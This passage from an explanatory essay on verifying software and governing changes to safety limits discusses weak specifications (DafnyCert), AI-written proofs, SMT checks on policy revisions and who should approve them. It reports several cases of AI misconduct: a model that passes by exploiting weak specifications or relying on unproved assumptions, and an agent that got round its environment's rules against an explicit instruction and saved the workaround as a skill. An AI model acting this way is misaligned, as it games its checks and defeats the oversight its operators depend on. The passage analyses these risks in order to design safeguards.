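A frozen specification also applies only to what the proof describes. In another experiment, the largest model had to fix real faults in Python projects. For each fault, it wrote a small program that captured the required behaviour, proved that program correct, and separately changed the project's code. Ma and colleagues graded the changes with tests the model could not see. In the last round of testing, 95 of the 109 small programs verified but only 79 of the changes passed, so at least 16 sound proofs accompanied a repair that did not work.

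### Testing how much a specification leaves open

If a frozen specification is only as good as its first version, someone has to test that version. Silva and colleagues built a tool for this called DafnyCert. It starts from a definition in which a specification is strong if it accepts exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it accepts more than one for some permitted input.

DafnyCert shows that a specification is weak by finding an altered version of the program that still verifies but gives a different answer on some input. In one example, the program has to calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a climber can manage, but the specification requires only that the answer not be negative. DafnyCert replaced the whole program with one that returns zero, and it verified. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463 and a climber who can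 manage a step of 1, the original program returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

DafnyCert shows that a specification is strong by calling the program twice on the same input and having the verifier prove that the answers match. The verifier can use only the specification, not the code, so the proof succeeds only if the specification allows just one answer for each input. The result is a file that anyone can check again without trusting DafnyCert.

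Silva and colleagues applied this to 3,910 small programs from two public collections. In the larger one, a language model had written a strong and a weak specification for each exercise. Of the 359 single-program files labelled strong, 252 (70 per cent) were weak. People had judged the specifications in the smaller collection, and of the roughly 185 they had labelled strong, 19 (about 10 per cent) were weak.

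To calculate the 70 per cent figure, the researchers had to exclude 2,612 programs that Dafny could not verify. Weak specifications are easier to prove, so they were probably overrepresented among the remaining programs, which would bias the estimate. Any process that keeps only what verifies will favour weak specifications in the same way, even if no model is trying to cheat.

Many of the gaps were crude. In a sample of 431 weak specifications, DafnyCert could expose about 296 just by replacing the program with one that returned default values, such as zero or an empty list.

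Finding such gaps took little computing time, about 53 seconds a program and 58 hours in all, and the tool settled 91 per cent of the cases automatically. But it needs a working program to start from, and the programs here were short exercises, not industrial software.

A strong specification can still be wrong. One that requires numbers in descending order permits only one output for each list, but that output is wrong if the user wanted ascending order. Silva and colleagues found a case in which the specification allowed only one behaviour, and that behaviour did not match the task.

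A weak specification can also be right, which matters more for the reactor. Its rule allows any temperature that keeps the hottest point at or below 350 °C. This is weak by DafnyCert's definition, but appropriate because the engineers want to rule out runaway and leave the rest to the operators. Most safety limits work like this. No tool can determine from the rule alone whether it should also have excluded 348 °C. A tool could only show people that the rule permits 348 °C and let them decide whether that is acceptable.

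### Cheap proofs and scarce judgement

Proofs have become much easier to produce. In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues gave off-the-shelf language models specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27 per cent in Lean, which mathematicians also use to check proofs. In October 2026, Ma and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 97.6 per cent of held-out DafnyBench tasks.

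The two sets of tasks differ, so the figures don't measure a year's progress exactly. They also don't show that models can verify arbitrary software. Half of the DafnyBench specifications have 16 lines or fewer. The model that Ma and colleagues trained on Dafny solved only 36.6 per cent of a set of Verus tasks, although that was double its score before training.

Success rates like these shift the difficulty from the proof to the specification. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a programme funded by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to develop mathematical guarantees for AI, Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The trust base is everything that people have to accept unchecked. It includes whether the specification is what people wanted, which a machine cannot check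 even if it can check a million lines of proof.

ARIA's thesis is a funding plan rather than a research finding, but the experiments support this part of it. The audit and the verifier could catch a false proof almost every time, but neither could detect that the cowbell specification was useless.

AI-written proofs may also make specifications easier to revise. Tan notes that published projects often need three to ten lines of proof for each line of code, and that large ones take experts years. Loosening a project's specification meant a great deal of work, since the old proof might no longer fit. If a model can rebuild the proof overnight, people no longer have to do that work. Tightening a specification becomes easier too, but the reactor company would earn money only from loosening it.

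### Who proposes and who adopts

Both readings of the evidence make more sense if one distinguishes the power to propose a specification from the power to adopt it. A model with both powers can always pass by changing the specification, while a model that can only propose changes needs someone else to approve them.

Banning AI systems from proposing specifications would go too far. The model that faced an impossible specification had found a real fault. It could verify, run, audit or submit a program, but it had no way to report that the task was unsolvable, and it tried an unproved assumption. A way to flag the fault would have been useful, provided that the model's score did not depend on whether anyone accepted its suggestion.

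The same ability makes models good at both exploiting and finding gaps in a specification. If a program that returns zero for every ladder meets the specification, a model could cheat by submitting it for credit, or it could send the program to the person who wrote the specification as a useful warning. Dalrymple and colleagues propose using AI to give such warnings, and Ammann plans tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

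Such tools could save reviewers a lot of time. The 500 specifications for the Python repairs have a median length of 117 lines, so together they run to very roughly 58,500 lines. Someone reading 100 lines an hour would need about 15 weeks of full-time work, and would probably start skimming. The same person could decide in seconds whether a specification should allow adding no rungs to a ladder that needs 462.

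Counterexamples only give reasons to tighten a specification, though, because they show where it permits something that people don't want. A proposal to raise the reactor's limit from 350 to 355 °C needs evidence about the reactor, and an AI system can produce a persuasive study as easily as a consultant can. It could also produce fifty and submit the best. If the company trained the system to increase output, its studies would favor a higher limit, as the ones that managers pay for do, and reviewers would have far more of them to read.

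The programme assumes that AI agents can speed up this work without anyone having to trust them blindly. Ammann lists as unsettled the related question of how much they can contribute, which still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. A checker can make up for an unreliable prover by rejecting bad proofs, but it will pass a bad specification, so an unreliable author of specifications is harder to guard against.

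## Rules for changing the verified envelope

Somebody has to decide whether to adopt a proposed change to the reactor's limit, whether it comes from an engineer or an AI system. The envelope is stored as files, so a computer can compare each revision with the version before it. This makes pressure to move the limit easier to see than ordinary drift, which builds up as habit and leaves no versions to compare. Whether that pressure is also easier to resist depends on what the comparison covers and who has to act on it.

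### Checking a change by proof

An SMT solver is a program that takes a set of logical and arithmetical conditions and looks for values that meet all of them. It either supplies such values or proves that none exist. To check a rise in S from 350 to 355 °C, engineers ask it for a hottest-point temperature t with

t ≤ 355 and t > 350.

The solver might return t = 352, giving the committee a concrete example of what the revision would newly permit. If the proposal lowered S to 345 °C, the solver would prove that no such t exists.

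Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs comparisons like this on a large scale. Its customers write policies that determine who may read which files, and a careless edit can expose private data to the whole internet. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes a tool that tests whether one policy permits anything that another forbids. In the paper's example, a strict policy lets students read an exam paper and lets teaching assistants read both the paper and the answers. A looser policy opens the whole course folder to everybody, except that students cannot read the answers. The looser policy lets any stranger read the answers, though both policies seem to protect them from students.

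AWS also offers the comparison as a check on edits, called *CheckNoNewAccess*. It takes the existing policy and the updated one, and returns PASS if the update allows no new access and FAIL if it might. Its only inputs are the two policies and their type. If a lecturer adds a student to the assistants' group, the student can read the answers, but the check cannot detect this because neither policy has changed.

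The reactor has the same blind spot. If engineers cut the hot-spot allowance h from 10 to 5 °C, the specification stays at 350 °C and a comparison of specifications finds nothing. The comparison has to cover everything that the specification and the world model permit together. Engineers should therefore ask for an average temperature T, which the controller sets directly, with

T + h(new) ≤ S(new) and T + h(old) > S(old).

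For the smaller allowance, any T above 340 °C and up to 345 °C meets both conditions. The table shows how much the two kinds of comparison can differ.

| Proposed revision | Comparing specifications alone | Comparing whole envelopes |
|---|---|---|
| S from 350 to 355 | Looser | Looser: 343 °C now passes |
| h from 10 to 5 | No change | Looser: 343 °C now passes |
| S from 350 to 347, h from 10 to 5 | Tighter | Looser: 341 °C now passes |
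| S from 350 to 355, h from 10 to 15 | Looser | No change |

The company could announce the revision in the third row as a stricter safety limit, and it would gain 2 °C.

Some revisions loosen one thing and tighten another. *ADDiff* (2014) presents a method for comparing versions of a procedure's flowchart, and treats two versions as incomparable if each allows something the other forbids. If a new rule allowed the reactor to reach 345 °C when the cooling water is below 15 °C but only 335 °C when it is warmer, the solver would return an example of each change, such as 343 °C with water at 12 °C, which is newly permitted, and 338 °C with water at 18 °C, which is newly forbidden.

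Engineers can run the same check on the whole history of a file. After the six increases of 5 °C, comparing each version with the one before gives a difference of 5 °C every time, but comparing the latest version with the one the committee first approved gives 30 °C and takes no extra work.

Comparing two descriptions cannot show which is right. Hot spots may be smaller than the engineers first thought, which would justify the larger envelope. The comparison also cannot detect changes in the reactor that are not reflected in the files, which require run-time monitoring.

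### Counting what no longer passes the verifier

Suppose the engineers exempt start-up from the verifier. If the solver compares only the settings that the verifier still checks, it finds no newly permitted settings. To find them, the solver has to treat everything outside the verifier's scope as permitted. It can then return an example such as start-up at 365 °C.

Engineers can also test the wording of the exemption. If they had asked whether the plant could stay in start-up for thirty days, they would have found before the rule took effect that operators could prolong start-up by changing the setting every few hours.

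Activity can leave the verifier's scope without anyone editing a file, as when a technician opens a steam valve by hand. The plant needs a separate measure of activity that bypasses the verifier. When start-up grew from half a day to three days a month, the unverified share of operating time rose from under 2 per cent to 10 per cent. Measuring hours would not reveal the open steam valve, so the engineers should also compare the heat carried off by the cooling water with the heat that the verified settings account for.

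### Where the comparison breaks down

The reactor's formulas involve only addition and comparison, which a solver handles almost instantly. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports similar speeds for Cedar, a newer AWS policy language. A typical comparison of two policies took under 20 milliseconds to prepare and under 40 to solve. Torlak also proved that these comparisons miss no new permission and raise no false alarm, provided the solver is correct. The proofs took about 500 hours.

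This works because Cedar's designers restricted what people can write in it. Cedar's groups can contain other groups, and the rule that no group may contain itself should hold for every group that could exist. But solvers tend to run out of time or return "unknown" when given conditions about every possible object. The Cedar tools therefore impose the rule only on the objects that the policies can reach, and Torlak's proof establishes that this gives the same answers as the full rule.

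The older AWS language allows wildcards in text, so in the worst case the time needed to analyse a policy could grow exponentially with its length. But Backes and colleagues found that their tool answered 99 per cent of real questions in under 160 milliseconds. Measuring how much a policy permits is harder than finding one example of something it permits, because solvers are not built to count. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* describes a method for testing whether a policy admits more than a given number of internet addresses, which takes under three seconds for 99.999 per cent of the policies evaluated.

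Questions about physical models are harder to settle. A realistic model of the reactor would include the exponential law by which reactions speed up with heat, and no known procedure settles every question that combines exponentials with ordinary arithmetic. For systems that combine continuous change with switching, such as a tank whose valve opens at a threshold, mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can determine which states are reachable. They have also proved that no general procedure can decide whether one arbitrary computer program permits everything that another does.

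Comparing envelopes is also logically harder than comparing specifications. A setting belongs to the envelope only if every outcome the model allows is acceptable. The solver must therefore find a setting for which all outcomes are acceptable under the new files and at least one is unacceptable under the old. This difficulty does not arise for the simple reactor, where checking one worst case, T + h, is enough.

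Engineers can often replace a difficult model with a simpler, more cautious one, though this causes some false alarms. If the solver still gives no answer, the safest rule is to treat the revision as a loosening. This gives the company a reason to write models that a solver can handle, since any other model would lead to a full review.

### Separating those who set the envelope from those who profit

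JPMorgan could tell without a solver that its new risk model halved the unit's measured risk, but it had no rule for sending such a change to the executive who had to approve a higher limit.

The AWS check has a similar weakness if a company relies on each editor to use it. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes it as an optional step, after which the same person reviews and saves the policy. A company could instead have its own software run the check and refuse any change that fails.

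The reactor needs an approval rule based on how a revision changes the envelope, regardless of which file was edited. If the comparison shows that the envelope has grown, the revision goes to an outside body that does not profit from running the reactor hotter. If the envelope has shrunk or stayed the same, the plant's engineers can approve the revision themselves. The outside body then reviews the smaller hot-spot allowance as well as the higher limit, but not spelling corrections.

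Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, applies the same separation to AI agents. In this design, no learned component may authorise a consequential action or change the boundary of its own authority, and a human approval lapses if the rule, the context or the component changes before the agent acts. Zabolotnii cites a reported incident in which an agent found a way around the rules of its task environment and used it despite an explicit instruction not to. The agent then stored the workaround as a reusable skill, without needing anyone's approval, and later refined it.

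Separation can fail even when the outside body is honest, because that body usually depends on the company for information. It may receive a valid proof about a plant that differs from the one in operation. Ammann lists this among the unsolved problems of the British programme on mathematical guarantees for AI. A regulator needs good reason to believe that a proof concerns the system in question, sometimes without seeing the company's secrets.

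An outside body can also check only for failures that somebody has thought of. Zabolotnii tested a strict rule that blocks an action if any check fails. An AI model from another company wrote the test cases without seeing the checks. The rule let through 35 of the 79 planted faults because no check looked for them. The cases were synthetic, so the rate is weak evidence about real systems, but a more independent judge using the same checks would have missed the same 35.

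### Letting the public choose the risk

A neutral expert can estimate the chance of a runaway, but has no special authority to decide how large a chance the neighbours should accept. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode society's criteria for risk, ideally set by collective deliberation.

Nuclear power and aviation already use a suitable format, the societal risk curve, which plots how often accidents may happen against how many people they kill. For example, a town might accept accidents that kill ten or more people at most once in 10,000 years, and accidents that kill a hundred or more at most once in 100,000 years. Engineers would then work out which temperature limit meets the curve.

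In October 2024, the programme Ammann directs offered £3.4 million for work on such questions, including how to settle differences between groups whose tolerances for risk cannot be reconciled. In May 2026, Ammann still listed this as one of the programme's open challenges.

Deliberation can fail at the reactor if pressure to run hotter shifts to the step where engineers translate the town's risk curve into a temperature limit. The curve stays at 1 in 100,000, but a consultant uses new failure rates to show that 345 °C meets it as well as 340 °C did.

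The other difficulty is that each resident has less reason than the company to attend meetings. In the earlier example, a runaway has a 0.5 per cent chance of happening over ten years and would cost the public £4.5 billion, so the public's expected loss is £22.5 million. The company expects to gain about £18.5 million after allowing for its own share of the damage, so the increase does more harm than good. But the loss comes to only about £110 a year for each of 20,000 residents, while the company can afford to send a lawyer to every meeting.

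### Asking for more evidence to loosen than to tighten

A rule that demands stronger evidence for raising a limit than for lowering it follows from the size of the possible losses. As before, raising the reactor's limit by 5 °C is worthwhile only if the chance that this causes a runaway is below 0.42 per cent, because a runaway would cost £5 billion in all. Lowering the limit from 340 to 335 °C costs about £23 million over ten years, so it is worthwhile if the chance that 340 °C would cause a runaway is above 0.46 per cent.

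The regulator should be more than 99.5 per cent sure that a looser envelope is safe before adopting it, but should tighten the current one if there is a one in two hundred chance that it is unsafe. The solver makes this practical by identifying which revisions enlarge the envelope. When a revision loosens some limits and tightens others, the looser part should have to meet the 99.5 per cent standard. Otherwise companies will add a small tightening to every loosening to avoid that standard.

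A change should also require every item on a list of evidence. If a committee adds up points instead, many uneventful batches can make up for a missing test. Zabolotnii compared a points rule with a strict rule that requires every item, using 174 constructed cases involving a coding agent. With its published example settings, the points rule let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked. After tuning in hindsight, it made the same decisions as the strict rule. A points rule can therefore work, but only if the threshold is so low that any single warning is enough to block an action.

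If the company knows that later increases will be hard to get, it has a reason to argue for a generous limit at the start, when nobody has much evidence. It also has a reason not to lower the limit as a precaution, because returning to 340 °C would require the full case for an increase.

### Permissions that expire

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. At the reactor, permission to run at 345 °C might expire after two years, returning the limit to 340 °C. Like run-time monitoring, this makes the managers responsible for showing that the evidence still holds.

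A shorter period also allows a stronger guarantee. At the earlier error rate of 0.0001 a day, the guarantee rises from 90 per cent over 1,053 days to 99.1 per cent over 90 days, but over twelve successive 90-day periods it falls back to about 90 per cent. Rerunning the same proof on the same files will always succeed, so renewal adds safety only if it requires something new, such as a fresh measurement of the hot spots.

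Renewal can become routine. In 2001 the US Congress gave sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act an expiry date at the end of 2005. It made fourteen of them permanent in 2006 and extended the other two repeatedly until they lapsed in 2020. The expiry dates made Congress debate the provisions each time, but only delayed permanence for most of them.

Whether a regulator will let a permission lapse depends on the consequences. If the reactor goes back to 340 °C, the company loses some profit, and the regulator can accept that. If the lapse would shut down a hospital or a power grid, the regulator will almost certainly renew the permission, whatever the evidence.

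### The regress objection

People can change these rules too. Suppose the regulator requires two clean tests in a small vessel before every increase of 5 °C. Getting around this requirement once is worth £2.1 million a year to the company, while abolishing it opens the way to all six increases, worth £9.9 million a year. The pressure on the revision rule may therefore be greater than the pressure on the limit. A rule protecting the revision rule would be worth just as much to remove, as would any further rule protecting that one.

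The US debt limit is the usual example. Congress sets a legal ceiling on federal debt and also votes for the taxes and spending that determine the debt. The ceiling was $45 billion in 1939 and reached $41.1 trillion in July 2025. By the US Treasury's count, Congress has raised the limit, temporarily extended it or revised its definition 78 times since 1960, 49 times under Republican presidents and 29 times under Democrats. Congress has acted several more times since that count.

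Drift can also move into what counts as debt while the US debt ceiling stays the same. When the debt nears the ceiling, the Treasury stops investing part of federal employees' retirement savings in government bonds, which reduces the debt that counts toward the limit, and repays the fund afterwards.

The 78 increases make the case look stronger than it is. The American economy grew more than three-hundredfold in nominal terms between 1939 and 2025, so even the most prudent government would have needed most of them. The debt limit also lacks nearly every protection described above. Congress both sets the limit and wants to exceed it, and without an increase the government would fail to pay its bills, which hardly anyone in Congress wants. Even delays are expensive. The Government Accountability Office estimated that the 2011 standoff raised federal borrowing costs by about $1.3 billion that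 year. Because enforcing the debt limit would be a disaster, it would be bound to give way even without a regress.

Independent fiscal councils offer a better test. These public bodies forecast a government's budget or check its forecasts, usually without any power over taxes or spending. A fiscal rule depends on a budget forecast much as a verified constraint depends on its world model. Suppose a deficit is heading for 3.2 per cent of GDP and taxes bring in 40 per cent of GDP. If the finance ministry overestimates GDP by one per cent, it will expect extra revenue of about 0.4 per cent of GDP and forecast a deficit of 2.8 per cent, inside the European limit of 3 per cent.

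A 2018 International Monetary Fund working paper by Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and others found that countries with fiscal councils had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts and complied better with their fiscal rules. The researchers called the evidence tentative. Governments that already meant to be careful may have been more likely to set up councils.

Governments also put pressure on fiscal councils. Hungary's government stopped funding its council's expert staff at the end of 2010, after the council had criticised the budget. In Britain, the government announced large tax cuts in September 2022 without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility. Investors sold government bonds, and the prime minister resigned within weeks. The crisis had other causes, including the way pension funds had invested. In 2024 Parliament passed a law to stop governments from bypassing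 the office on major measures.

I think the regress objection is correct that any rule can be revised, but not every level gives way as easily as the one below it. People can see a council being removed and understand it without knowing anything about forecasts, whereas few would notice an optimistic growth figure. For the reactor, a comparable body would measure the hot spots every year and publish the result, with no power over the limit. People could at least easily see what happened to that body. The yearly scientific advice on European fish stocks worked in much this way, and the amount by which ministers exceeded it shrank.

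### The cost of a limit that is too hard to change

One could try to end the regress by making the limit almost impossible to revise. How much would be lost depends on how good the revision process would otherwise have been. Suppose the operators of a hundred reactors like this one are each considering an increase from 340 to 345 °C. As before, the chance that runaway begins in the new range is about 8 per cent, and a test in a small vessel gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time. Suppose also that any reactor raised into the dangerous range runs away within ten years.

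| Rule | Increases approved | Extra profit over ten years | Expected runaways | Expected loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raise the limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise it without a test | 100 | £1.9 billion | 8.3 | £41.7 billion | −£39.7 billion |
| One clean test | 87 or 88 | £1.8 billion | 0.4 | £2.1 billion | −£0.3 billion |
| Two clean tests | 83 | £1.7 billion | 0.02 | £0.1 billion | +£1.6 billion |

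A frozen limit is better than a careless process and slightly better than a mediocre one, but it gives up £1.6 billion compared with a good one. The choice depends on whether people expect the two tests to be carried out honestly and remain independent for ten years. Milesi-Ferretti's model of fiscal rules led to a similar compromise, because overly strict rules left governments unable to respond to a downturn.

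Germany has tried something close to a frozen limit. Since 2009 its constitution has restricted the federal government's structural deficit, the part not due to the business cycle, to 0.35 per cent of GDP. Amending the constitution takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers of parliament. When the government moved €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing rights into a climate fund, the Constitutional Court annulled the transfer in November 2023. In March 2025 parliament kept the 0.35 per cent limit but amended the constitution to exempt defence spending above 1 per cent of GDP and to create a €500 billion infrastructure fund outside the limit.

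The rule blocked a disguised change and forced an open one, which needed votes from outside the governing parties. But critics had complained for years that the rule left railways and bridges short of money, and the pressure eventually led to a change in what the rule covered.

A limit that is hard to raise may also be hard to lower. If the engineers discover deposits that could lower the runaway temperature to 338 °C, a two-year procedure would leave the reactor permitted to run at 340 °C in the meantime. The plant needs a quick way to lower the limit. For example, any shift engineer could be allowed to cut it by 5 °C at once. If the regulator did not confirm the cut within 90 days, it would lapse, and the company could return to 340 °C without making the full case for an increase. A false alarm would cost about £570,000, which is small compared with the cost of a runaway, but large enough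 that managers would soon want a say in who may cut the limit.
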